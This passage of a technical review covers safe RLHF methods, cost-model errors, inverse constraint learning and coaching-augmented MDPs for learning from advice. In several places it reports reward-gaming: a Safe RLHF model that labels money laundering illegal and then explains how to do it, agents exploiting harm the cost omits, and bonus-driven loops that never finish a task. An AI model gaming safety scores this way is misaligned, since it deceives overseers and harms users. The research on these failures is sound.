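| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction training only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

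The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF was well under the cost limit on average, but the same cost model classified almost a quarter of its answers as unsafe. RePO cut that share to 8.5% and slightly raised average helpfulness, which Safe RLHF had lowered. Both methods had also used this cost model in training, so its scores may overstate their safety. GPT-4 rated far more answers unsafe but ranked the methods in the same order.

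Another remedy is to limit the rate of unsafe answers directly, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe answer and 0 for each safe one. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) does this for models that handle text and images, with one limit on harmful answers and another on refusals of legitimate requests. Very safe answers earn no extra credit under this cost, but the rates are only as accurate as the scorer that measures them.

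### Guarantees about the average and the tail

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a sample, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method trains the model against a pessimistic estimate of the cost, the sample average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then uses held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost, and returns no model if that bound is above the limit.

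The designer chooses δ, the maximum chance of returning a model whose true average is over the limit. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, none of the returned models was over the limit. That fits the guarantee, but it is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. In single runs with five limits from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

HC-RLHF still has the averaging problem. The costs in the 100-prompt example have a standard deviation of 1.8, so the standard error of their average is 0.18. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound is −0.4 + 1.29 × 0.18, or about −0.17, and the model passes.

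The meaning of the limit is also unclear, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone. Without the safety labels, a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, so the test can be statistically sound and still use the wrong threshold.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present RAD, a method that uses the whole distribution of costs, in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. RAD is based on stochastic dominance. If we separately sort the costs of the new model's answers and those of a reference model's answers from lowest to highest, the new model's cost should be no higher at any position. The researchers report that RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate benchmark, and remained competitive in helpfulness.

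In practice RAD uses a weaker condition. It adds up the improvements over the reference model and requires the total to reach a set amount, ignoring the positions where the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model has 90 answers with a cost of 0 and 10 with a cost of +5, and the new model has 90 at −1 and 10 at +6. The average improvement, counted this way, is 0.9, although the worst answers have become more harmful. A designer can avoid this by giving more weight to the highest costs. If only the worst 10% count, the improvement is zero.

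### Errors in the cost model

All of these methods depend on a cost model that can be wrong. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round, but a later version trained on data from all three rounds was correct on only 85.8%.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, trace some errors in the cost function to annotators' rankings. When annotators compare two harmless answers, they still have to rank one as more harmful, which raises its cost. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and give a safe answer a positive cost.

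They also found that the model reacted to alarming words. It classified an answer as unsafe for telling a novelist that a character cannot realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith.

Their replacement learns only from safe/unsafe labels and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. In a test on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, it marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. The older cost model marked only 94 (about 9%) as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. In Peng and colleagues' test, however, a Safe RLHF cost model passed about 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers. The prompts differed, but such a large gap suggests that the two groups also applied the cost model or its threshold differently.

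Pandit and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the average excess over the limit, as in FCPO. Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts and preferred it 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. The cost model, its training data and the penalty all changed together, so the comparison does not separate their effects. By contrast, Dai and colleagues had found that a cost taken from a safety classifier reduced harm much less than one that also used rankings.

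The word "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem that a large enough penalty keeps the average excess small. The experiments used a moderate penalty that worked well in trials, so the theorem does not certify the trained model.

An inaccurate scorer can also push training in the wrong direction. In *Safety as a Budget*, one scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. With that error, a true rate of 2% is measured as 18%, so if the limit is 5%, the multiplier keeps rising even though the model is within the limit. In the experiment, the multiplier on refusals climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0 although the true rate of excessive refusal was only 2%. The constrained model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of held-out harmful requests, hardly better than the 8.9% for ordinary training.

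The training algorithm can distort an accurate cost too. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several answers to each prompt and divides their scores by the standard deviation within the group. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) shows that if the reward and costs are combined before this division, changing one cost's multiplier also changes the effect of the reward and the other costs. Suppose the reward and two costs are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both multipliers are 1. Raising the first multiplier to 3 increases the standard deviation of the combined score from 1.7 to 3.3, which nearly halves the effect of the reward and of the second cost. Scaling each signal separately prevents this. Girgis and de Schaetzen report better adherence to constraints, with task performance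 at least as good, in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

Other recent work aims to reduce the computing resources that constrained training needs. Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computation this takes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer.

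### Inferring a constraint from behaviour

People often follow rules they have never written down, and a learner can try to infer those rules from their behaviour. Inverse constraint learning assumes that an expert maximises a known reward subject to an unknown constraint. The learner looks for a cost function and a limit that would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

The learner can infer a constraint from the rewards that an expert passes up. If an experienced lorry driver always takes the safe road for a reward of 4 when the fast road offers 10, the learner can infer that something rules out the fast road. It can infer more from a driver who takes the fast road on a quarter of trips, because a limit of 0.25 on a cost of 1 per fast trip would produce that behaviour. A limit of 1 on a cost of 4 would produce it too, but this ambiguity is harmless because both permit the same policies.

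Other ambiguities matter more. Suppose there is also a hill road with a reward of 3 and no complaints. The driver never takes it because the safe road has a higher reward, so the demonstrations don't show whether the hill road is forbidden. Two learners can fit these demonstrations perfectly, one treating the hill road as allowed and the other treating it as forbidden. If the hill road's reward later rises to 12, the first learner will take it every time and the second never will.

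The problem gets worse if the reward is unknown too. A driver who always takes the safe road may be obeying a ban on the fast road, or may dislike complaints and count each one as a loss of 7. In the second case, the fast road is worth 10 − 7 = 3 to the driver, less than the safe road's 4. If the fast road's reward rises to 12, a driver who dislikes complaints will switch to it, since it is now worth 5, while a driver obeying the ban will stay on the safe road.

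A learner could also forbid everything the expert did not do. This would fit any set of demonstrations, but it would prevent the agent from finding a better policy or coping with a new situation. Choosing the weakest constraint that fits is too permissive, because it allows every action the expert had no reason to try. Demonstrations with different rewards, examples of forbidden behaviour, or direct questions to the expert would narrow the possible constraints.

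### Rules in ordinary language

A written rule can cover situations that no demonstration includes. To use the rule in a CMDP, a system has to translate it into a cost function, but the wording often omits details needed to specify the model. "Do not reveal private data" does not define private data or specify whether revealing two addresses should have twice the cost of revealing one. It does suggest a cost limit of zero, while "avoid disturbing the village" does not suggest a particular limit.

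*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes a system that would learn constraints from good and bad examples. It would infer the reward and cost functions together, then train a policy with adjustable multipliers and limited updates. It would also reduce the average cost in the worst cases, to protect against unfamiliar or hostile inputs. The formal description includes a function that maps a written rule to a cost.

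The experiment is much simpler. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that the program describes in sentences such as "You are in room (2, 3)". One cell is dangerous, and a second becomes dangerous after 100 rounds of training. The reward is fixed in advance. The cost is a table with one entry for each combination of cell and move, which the program fills in from routes labelled safe or unsafe. No part of the experiment translates a written rule into a cost. A fixed penalty of 0.5 replaces the multipliers.

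Over ten trials, the agent with the learned cost entered danger an average of 0.83 times per route before the change and 1.52 times after it. The figures were 1.76 and 2.59 with no cost, and 1.10 and 1.86 with a cost written by hand. The learned cost helped, but the results varied widely between trials, and the agent reached the goal safely only about a fifth of the time. It adapted to the second dangerous cell because the program supplied new labelled routes, and a real system would need another source for them.

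The labels also make the constraint less precise, because every move on an unsafe route counts as a violation in training, including the harmless moves before the dangerous one. Chua and colleagues found that some safe moves had slightly raised costs, which is what such labels would produce.

In a second test, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the same grid and recorded no violations. But its safe success rate was 20%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, as would happen if two of the ten trials always succeeded and the other eight never did. With the hand-written cost, DistilBERT succeeded 90% of the time, with 0.08 violations per route before the change. An agent that never moves also commits no violations, so the absence of violations is weak evidence that the model had learned the constraint.

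### Harm that the cost leaves out

A common objection to CMDPs is that the agent has no reason to avoid any harm the cost omits. Suppose a new road with a reward of 9 opens through a nature reserve. Nobody lives there to complain, so its cost is 0 however much wildlife the lorries kill. Without a limit, the driver would always take the fast road. With the limit of 0.25, the best policy uses the reserve on 75% of trips, for a return of 9.25, so the constraint moves harm from the fast road to the reserve, where nobody measures it.

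Language models can exploit similar gaps in a cost function. Pandit and colleagues describe a Safe RLHF model that called money laundering illegal and then explained how to do it. If a cost model's score depends mainly on wording, adding a warning may lower the cost more easily than withholding the instructions. A single answer cannot show that the model learned this from training, but training against a cost model with that weakness would encourage it.

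One response is to make the cost or the limit more conservative. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains anything that could help a malicious user, regardless of the user's apparent intent. This catches more borderline harm but also counts some legitimate help as unsafe. A stricter limit works when the cost measures the right thing inaccurately, just as HC-RLHF's pessimistic estimate works for sampling error. In the nature reserve example, a stricter limit makes the problem worse, because with a limit of 0 the driver goes through the reserve on every trip.

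Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the cost is and assume the worst where data are scarce. A driver with records of 1,000 village trips and none from the reserve would then assign the reserve a high cost until somebody checked it. This helps only while the estimate is uncertain. After 1,000 trips through the reserve without a complaint, the driver would estimate the cost as zero with high confidence, even though complaints are the wrong measure of it.

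Correcting that kind of mistake requires a person to look at what the agent does and change the cost. From their second round onwards, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the latest model, then added the successful prompts to the training set and collected new labels. This can uncover harms nobody anticipated, because the attacks target the model's current behaviour. But it is expensive and finds some problems only after the model has learned to cause them. Users also keep changing their prompts, and HC-RLHF's guarantee no longer holds once the prompts differ from those in its safety test.

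## The coaching-augmented MDP and what it adds to the standard model

A person who watches an agent learn can do more than correct its cost function. They can also tell it what to do next, and the coaching-augmented MDP (CAMDP) adds a channel for that kind of help. Watkins and colleagues define it as a multi-task MDP with a set of coaching functions:

(S, A, P, r, ρ, γ, p(τ), C), where C = {C¹, C², …, Cⁿ}

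The first seven ingredients are the same as before. Each coaching function supplies one form of advice. The agent may receive a piece of advice c at every step or only occasionally, and the coach can be a person or a program.

The CAMDP is defined more loosely than the CMDP. Its definition does not specify what a coaching function depends on or what values it can return, and Watkins and colleagues state that they use the mathematics as a formalism and make no provable claims about it. Conclusions about the best policy in a CAMDP come from the theory of ordinary MDPs.

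### Forms of advice

Watkins and colleagues used three simulated environments: the grid world of rooms and objects, a maze in which the agent is a moving point, and a similar maze for a four-legged robot. Their examples of advice range from single moves to short sentences.

| Form of advice | Example | How often it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Turn left | Every step |
| Direction | Head along (0.17, −0.23) | Every step |
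| Waypoint | Go to (3, 4) | Occasionally |
| Language sub-goal | "Go to the yellow door" | Occasionally |

When advice is occasional, the agent keeps using the last piece it received. If the coach gives a waypoint relative to the agent's position, that advice can become wrong as the agent moves. For example, if the advice is "three squares right" and the agent moves two squares right, the waypoint is now one square away, but the advice is still "three squares right". In the grid world, where a new waypoint arrives after 2 to 20 steps, the agent also sees how long ago the current one arrived, which helps it account for its own movement.

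Watkins and colleagues present this as rich supervision. In a safe-rl-team write-up of the paper, a group that extended the published code disputes the word "rich" because most of the advice is a pair of numbers. That is a fair description of the mazes. The grid world also uses sentences, although a script produces them in most of the experiments.

### How advice differs from reward

Reward evaluates what the agent has just done, while advice concerns what it should do next. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, similarly distinguish feedback on past actions from guidance about future ones. Corrective feedback has features of both, because it arrives after a mistake but specifies the action the agent should have taken.

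In principle, a complete reward function contains everything an agent needs to work out the best action, but a learning agent sees only the reward for the action it took.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, quantify the difference between recommending an action and judging one. Recommending one of eight possible actions conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, while a yes-or-no judgement conveys at most 1. If all eight actions are equally likely to be right, an agent that receives only yes-or-no judgements needs 4.4 of them on average to find the right action, and it has to return to the same state each time.

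Bignold and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Griffith and colleagues, in which a simulated person either recommended actions or judged them. Recommendations usually helped the agent more, even when some were wrong. But each recommendation also carried more information than a judgment, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of getting advice before acting from the benefit of getting more information.

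Real people may not behave like the simulated one, so Bignold and colleagues ran a trial with twenty participants who knew nothing about machine learning. The ten who recommended actions were more accurate than the ten who judged them, gave more advice per episode and were willing to help for longer. The groups were small, but the result goes against the worry that recommending actions is harder for the teacher, who has to know the right action rather than just recognise a good result.

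Several older methods rely on a person's judgements of the agent's behaviour. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a trainer scores the agent's actions as it works. The agent learns to predict the score for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest predicted score. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH, which treats each score as an estimate of the action's advantage over the agent's current behaviour and adjusts the policy directly. Despite the method's name, the trainer doesn't tell the agent what to do next. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, and proposed a variant that they prove converges for all three (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021). In preference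 learning, a person says which of two clips of behaviour is better, so each comparison gives one bit of information.

Watkins and colleagues criticise these methods mainly for conveying too little information per judgement. Another difference matters more for the definition. In the problem that COACH addresses, the trainer's scores replace the environment's reward, and preference learning infers a reward from the person's comparisons, so in both cases the person decides what the agent should learn to do. In a CAMDP the reward function still determines that, and the coach only helps the agent learn it.

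### Why the final policy sees no advice

The coach is present in training but not in deployment, so the agent's final policy is π(a|s,τ), which does not depend on c. Its objective is still the expected return averaged over tasks, as in the multi-task MDP.

Advice appears neither in this objective nor in the set of policies the agent may choose from. Two CAMDPs that differ only in their coaches therefore have the same best policies, even if one coach is an expert and the other deliberately gives bad advice. Advice can still change how quickly the agent finds a good policy.

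Suppose Sam's friend gives the bad advice "never party". The best policy, partying only when healthy, is still worth 35.71 from a healthy start, but if Sam obeys and never learns what healthy partying is worth, Sam gets 32.81. Bignold and colleagues warn that, with recommendations in general, an agent that never tries the actions a teacher discourages may never find the optimal policy.

During training the agent can also use an advice-conditional policy q(a|s,τ,c), which takes the advice as an input. If the coach knows only what the state and task already contain, the best such policy cannot outperform the best advice-free one. An agent that follows such a coach is using another rule for choosing actions, and no rule achieves a higher expected return than V*. The advice is still valuable because the agent has not yet learned what the state implies.

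Language-model researchers use a similar arrangement. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes training an agent with coaching notes that it no longer receives once deployed.

### What the model assumes about the coach

A coach may have information that the agent cannot observe. Watkins and colleagues say coaching is useful when it gives local guidance towards a goal that the agent could infer from its current observation. The definition of a CAMDP does not require this.

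Suppose one of two short roads floods each night at random, and only the lorry driver's coach hears the flood report. The clear short road earns a reward of 10, the flooded one earns 0, and a long road that never floods earns 7. With advice, the driver takes the clear short road and earns 10 every day. Each short road is the right choice half the time, so a driver who learns by copying those trips and then drives without advice will pick one at random and earn 5 on average. The best policy without advice is to take the long road for 7, but the coached trips contain no example of it.

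*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) proves the general version of this result. When a student imitates a teacher who sees more, the student learns the teacher's average behaviour across all the situations the student cannot tell apart. The remedy is to imitate only where the student could in principle reproduce the teacher's choices, and to learn from reward elsewhere.

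Watkins and colleagues also assume that the coach is fixed and don't model the coach explicitly, so the agent has no estimate of the coach's reliability or goals. This keeps the model simple, because the agent can treat advice as one more part of its observation.

People do not always behave like a fixed function, though. MacGlashan and colleagues asked participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares, and to rate each step from −50 to 50. For the first two episodes, some participants saw the dog do the task badly, others saw it do passably and the rest saw it do well. In the third episode, every dog took the same passable route. The first step of that route received an average rating of 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. Since the step was identical, participants must have taken the dog's earlier behaviour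 into account. The experiment measured ratings, not advice, but a coach who gives directions may well adjust them to the learner too.

A coach who adapts needs their own goal. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this case with the roles reversed: the coach is an AI system and the learner is a person. They are two players with separate rewards. The learner wants to perform the task well, while the coach is rewarded for how well the learner could perform alone. The coach has to give enough help to prevent failures that teach the learner nothing, without making the learner dependent on that help.

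In a CAMDP the two aims do not diverge in this way. The final policy receives no advice, so the agent's objective is already to perform well without the coach. But the model cannot represent a coach who withholds advice so that the agent will learn more.

### A CAMDP contains no constraint

The definition of a CAMDP includes no cost g or limit d, so it has no separate set of feasible policies and allows every policy that the multi-task MDP allows.

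A coach in a CAMDP can say "keep out of that room", but the sentence is only an input to the learning process, and nothing in the model makes the agent comply. The word "advice" can obscure this. Najar and Chetouani cite a 1981 definition of advice that includes "behavioral constraints", and the first working advice-taking system used such rules to play cards.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The route through a workshop takes five moves and the route around it takes ten, so the discounted rewards are 6.6 and 3.9. The coach says "keep out of the workshop" before every move. In the CAMDP, this advice is neither part of the objective nor a constraint, so the best policy is still to go through the workshop. A robot that learns to go around it loses 2.7 in discounted reward.

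In a CMDP, the designer would give entering the workshop a cost of 1 and set the limit to 0. The short route would then be infeasible, and the best feasible policy would be to go around. The designer could also add a penalty to the reward. If the robot loses 5 for entering the workshop on its second move, the short route is worth only 2.1 and going around is best. The advice then agrees with the reward and may keep the robot from having to enter the workshop to discover the penalty, but the penalty would make the longer route best even without a coach.

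Advice can still make an agent safer in practice. A robot that follows its coach will stay out of the workshop during training, and a policy that copies the robot's behaviour may stay out afterwards. Watkins and colleagues write that systems learning around people "need to be especially safe", but their definition has no term for safety. Entering the workshop is not a violation in the model, and there is no limit on the number of entries. Making the advice binding would take an additional mechanism.

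The CAMDP also doesn't limit how much advice an agent can receive. Reducing human effort is the main reason for coaching, but the objective doesn't distinguish between an agent that needs advice at every step and one that needs it once. Watkins and colleagues count the advice separately in their experiments.

### A version that rewards obedience

The safe-rl-team write-up defines the CAMDP differently. It adds a second reward, which the coach gives when the agent follows the advice:

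R_CAMDP = R(s,a) + R_coach(s,a)

The agent then maximises this sum with a policy that still receives the advice cₜ. The new reward is labelled "RCMDP" in one place, which could suggest a constrained MDP, but this version has no limit either.

The extra term comes from the original paper, where Watkins and colleagues use a reward r(s,a,c) for following advice only while the agent is learning what the advice means, which it must do before it can use it. The write-up gives an example in which the coach points up, along (0,1). A move along (0, 0.5) earns 0.5, and a move along (1, −0.5) loses 0.5. This is a sensible way to teach the meaning of "up", but making the reward part of the definition changes the problem, because it gives the agent a reason to obey even when obeying is worse for the task.

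Suppose the lorry driver's coach always recommends the safe road, which has a reward of 4, while the fast road has a reward of 10. Under the original definition, the fast road is still the best choice. If the coach adds a bonus of 7 for compliance, the safe road is worth 11 and becomes the best choice, but with a bonus of 5 it is worth 9 and the fast road is still better. The best policy therefore depends on whether the bonus is above or below 6. This threshold equals the optimal multiplier in the constrained version of this example, because a bonus for one road has the same effect as a fixed penalty on the other.

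The set of policies also changes. A policy of doing whatever the coach says can be optimal in this version, but it is useless after the coach leaves. The two formal problems have different requirements, but both procedures end with the same kind of policy because the write-up then trains an advice-free policy by imitation, as Watkins and colleagues do.

Extra rewards can also keep an agent from finishing its task. Suppose a robot is one step from a charging point, where it earns 3 and the episode ends. The coach gives a bonus of 1 for every step towards the charger, and γ is 0.9. Finishing at once earns 3 + 1 = 4. If the robot steps away and back forever, it collects the bonus on every second step, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7, so the best policy is never to finish. MacGlashan and colleagues report that treating human feedback as reward often produces such loops.

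Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed which extra rewards are safe to add. They have the form

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ, called a potential, is any function of the state, such as closeness to the goal. Over an episode the terms cancel one another. Each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with matching discounts, so all that remains is −φ(s₀), provided φ is bounded and is zero once the episode ends. No policy can change that amount. If the charging robot's potential is 1 when it is one step away and 0 elsewhere, finishing at once is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and going back and forth forever is worth −1. The difference is 3, as it was without the bonus. Any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the MDP. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the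 guarantee to cases where the optimal policy is random.

Few coaches could express their advice as a potential. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) identifies a flaw in an earlier method for learning a suitable potential from any advice, and proposes leaving the reward unchanged. Its method, PIES, uses the advice to influence which action the agent picks during learning, and gradually reduces this influence to zero. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained this way converges, under the method's stated conditions, to an optimal policy even if the advice is misleading, and good advice can still speed up learning.

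## How an agent learns from a coach, and what the experiments found

A CAMDP lets an agent receive advice but doesn't specify how the agent learns from it. Watkins and colleagues propose a method with three phases. In the grounding phase, the agent learns what advice means. In the improvement phase, a coach guides the agent through a new task with advice, and a policy that takes no advice learns to copy the resulting behaviour. In the evaluation phase, that policy does the task without the coach.

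For example, a point agent in a small maze starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (4, 3). A wall blocks the direct way, and the shortest open path runs east to (4, 1) and then north. The coach gives each waypoint as an offset from the agent's current position, so its first advice is (3, 0). Once the agent reaches the corner, the next advice is (0, 2).

### Grounding

To an untrained agent, (3, 0) is just two more numbers in its observation. The agent learns their meaning by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward r(s,a,c) for following the advice. The advice-conditional policy q(a|s,τ,c) maximises

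E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, cₜ) ], with τ drawn from p(τ)

The training tasks can be much easier than the agent's later tasks, because they only need to teach it to follow directions. In the maze with the moving point, the walls, starting position and goal change every episode, and the agent earns a reward each time it reaches another waypoint on the shortest path. After enough episodes, q moves the point east when the first number is positive and north when the second is positive.

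For the four-legged robot, the reward at each step depends on the angle between the direction its body moved and the best direction. The reward is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The robot also gets an additional reward at each waypoint.

Following a direction is easier than solving a whole task because the agent finds out almost immediately whether it was right. In the grid world, Watkins and colleagues used a discount factor of 0 when the advice named the next action and 0.25 for other forms of advice. With a factor of 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward. With 0.25, a reward five steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value. An agent that discounts future rewards this heavily could not plan a route through the rooms, but it doesn't need to during grounding because the coach does the planning.

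Agents with advice learned the training tasks faster than agents without it, but some forms of advice were much harder to learn than others. The offset (3, 0) and the waypoint (4, 1) contain the same information, since the agent knows its own position and could subtract it. But the network has to learn to do the subtraction, and agents learned far more easily from offsets. The four-legged robot barely improved when its advice consisted of plain waypoints.

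### Bootstrapping a harder form of advice

An agent that understands one form of advice can use it to learn another. The coach gives both forms at every step. A policy that understands the easy form, c_easy, chooses the actions, and a new policy q′ learns to choose the same actions when it sees only the hard form, c_hard. It maximises

E[ log q′(a | s, τ, c_hard) ], with a chosen by q(a | s, τ, c_easy)

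In the maze, the first policy receives (3, 0) as input and moves east. The record for q′ pairs the same move with the waypoint (4, 1) instead of (3, 0). Over many mazes, q′ learns which way to move for any combination of position and waypoint, without reward or trial and error. Watkins and colleagues call this bootstrap distillation. It was much faster than reinforcement learning and worked even for forms of advice that the agent had failed to learn through reward.

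"Low-level" advice arrives at every step, while "high-level" advice arrives less often. The easier form was not always low-level. Bootstrapping started with action advice in the grid world, but with offset waypoint advice, a high-level form, in both mazes.

The double advice takes no extra effort when the coach is scripted, but a person would have to give every instruction twice. That makes bootstrapping harder to justify if people do all the coaching.

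### Advice distillation

The agent now understands advice and meets a new task. In the improvement phase it follows a coach through that task, and the advice-free policy π learns from the record, a technique known as behavioural cloning. It maximises

E[ log π(a | s, τ) ], with a chosen by q(a | s, τ, c)

The advice c influenced the actions in the record, but π does not take it as an input. Suppose the coached agent went north 9 times and east once in one corner of the maze. If π goes north with probability p and east otherwise, its score for those ten moves is 9 log p + log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.9. Cloning therefore reproduces the frequencies in the record, including the mistakes. The formula contains no reward, so π can improve only if the coached behaviour improves.

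Training alternates between coaching and copying. In the mazes, each round added 800 steps of coached behaviour to the record, and π then trained for 100 updates on samples from the whole record.

A person could demonstrate the task instead of giving advice, but a demonstration requires a decision at every step. A 60-step route would take 60 decisions, compared with two waypoints in the example. Some robots are also too hard for a person to steer. Watkins and colleagues had no way to demonstrate walking with the four-legged robot, but a person can easily click on the next corner of its maze.

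The method depends on advice meaning the same thing in a new task as in the old ones. An offset of (3, 0) means "go three squares east" in any maze, so q can follow it in a new one. Watkins and colleagues argue that local advice generalises well for this reason, although in many of their results it did not.

The experiments also tested training the agent to predict the advice instead of receiving it as an input. This worked slightly better than learning from reward alone but less well than distillation, and it did not speed up learning for the four-legged robot.

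### Advice given afterwards

A well-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that the record contains only states the coached agent visited, so π has no examples to follow once it strays from them. If π makes a wrong move in 1% of steps, it has a 45% chance of making at least one on a 60-step route, and it may then be stuck in a part of the maze where the coached agent never went.

A variant of the improvement phase addresses this and also frees the coach from having to watch in real time:

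1. The advice-free policy π attempts the task alone, badly at first.
2. The coach looks at the recorded attempt and gives advice for several points along it.
3. The advice-conditional policy q works out a good action for every recorded state, using that advice.
4. π learns to choose those actions.

Suppose π takes the point into a dead end at (2, 3). The coach marks that moment with the offset (0, −2), and q turns the advice into a series of moves south. The next version of π is trained on these moves, which lead out of the dead end. The procedure resembles DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert provides the right actions for the states that a learner visits. Here the coach marks only a few moments, and q fills in the moves.

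For the moving point and the four-legged robot, advice given afterwards worked as well as live advice or better. In the grid world, it worked less well than live advice, possibly because an untrained policy reaches situations where q interprets the advice incorrectly and so produces wrong labels.

The coach's advice states what to do next from a given state, even when the coach is looking at the past, as when marking a dead end with (0, −2). It therefore differs from what *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) calls "hindsight" feedback, which comments on past actions, for example by warning that the agent is getting too close to an enemy.

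### The 2021 experiments

Watkins and colleagues call the moving point's maze Point Maze, the four-legged robot's maze Ant Maze and the grid world BabyAI. The BabyAI tests used seven tasks that differed from the training tasks. In one, the agent had to find an object among 60 distractors instead of 18. In another, the target was always yellow, a colour never used for targets in training. Others involved a locked door that required a matching key. The coach was a script in all of the main experiments.

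The experiments compared kinds of supervision by counting "advice units". Each piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward counted as one unit, on the assumption that a person would have to supply it.

The table shows how often the advice-free policy succeeded in each maze, averaged over three training runs. The reward-only agents were given their task but had no coach.

| Maze | Direction advice | Offset waypoints | Demonstrations | Reward only |
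|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 6×6 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Point, 7×10 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Point, 10×10 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Point, 13×13 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Ant, 3×3 | 0.25 | 0.80 | not possible | 0.00 |
| Ant, 6×6 | 0.04 | 0.55 | not possible | 0.00 |
| Ant, 7×10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not possible | 0.00 |

These figures were measured after 300,000 training "steps". These are probably units of advice, because offset waypoints beat direction advice in the table, while agents with low-level advice learned at least as fast when Watkins and colleagues counted steps in the environment. If so, the agents in each row of the table had received the same amount of supervision, but the agent with waypoints had spent much longer in the maze.

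Direction advice and demonstrations gave similar results in Point Maze, as expected, since both used one unit of the budget per step. Waypoints used less, so the agent got more experience from the same budget. The advantage was large in the 6×6 maze, where coaching with offsets raised success from 27% to 99%. It was still clear in the 13×13 maze, but the coached agent failed more than half the time.

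The four-legged robot's results varied a good deal between runs. The 0.80 in the smallest maze has a spread of 0.21 over three runs, so it is not reliably better than the 0.77 for plain waypoints. In the 7×10 maze, the robot never succeeded with any form of advice.

Success rates in BabyAI were lower. On average across the seven test tasks, offset waypoints led to success in 36% of attempts, scripted sentences in 33%, and action advice and demonstrations in 26% each. Agents that learned from reward alone succeeded in 6%. No method exceeded 66% on any task.

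### What the savings compare

The paper's best-known figures are an 8-fold saving in supervision over demonstrations and a more than 20-fold saving over learning from reward. Both come from the four Point Maze tests and use offset waypoints, the form of advice that worked best there. They cover all the supervision needed to train each agent until it stopped improving, including the grounding phase. Watkins and colleagues say in their introduction that the 20-fold saving applied across puzzle-solving, navigation and locomotion, but they report the calculation only for Point Maze.

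An 8-fold saving over four mazes means that grounding the agent and coaching it through all four took about half as much supervision as demonstrating one average maze. The saving depends on how many tasks the agent learns after grounding. If grounding takes 900,000 units of supervision and coaching saves 100,000 units on each new task, the agent needs nine tasks to break even. Watkins and colleagues say that breaking even in Ant Maze may take many more than the three test mazes they used.

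The 20-fold figure is a lower bound in that Watkins and colleagues could not run the reward-only agents long enough to match the others. But the way they counted advice makes coaching look better than it is. The reward-only agents in Point Maze received a reward at every step, as they explain in a later revision, and each reward counted as one advice unit. In practice a program would compute those rewards, and people would only spend time writing it. Giving a reward only at each waypoint would also have used far fewer units per step, although they found a reward at every step more efficient for these agents.

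The 8-fold figure doesn't have that problem, since people do provide demonstrations one action at a time. But it assumes a waypoint takes no more effort than a single demonstrated action. If each waypoint took eight times as long, the advantage would disappear. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat all forms of advice as equal effort. They say a yes-or-no reward or a waypoint is quick to give, a sentence takes somewhat longer, and a finely graded reward may be hard for a person to get right, however long they take.

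### Trials with people

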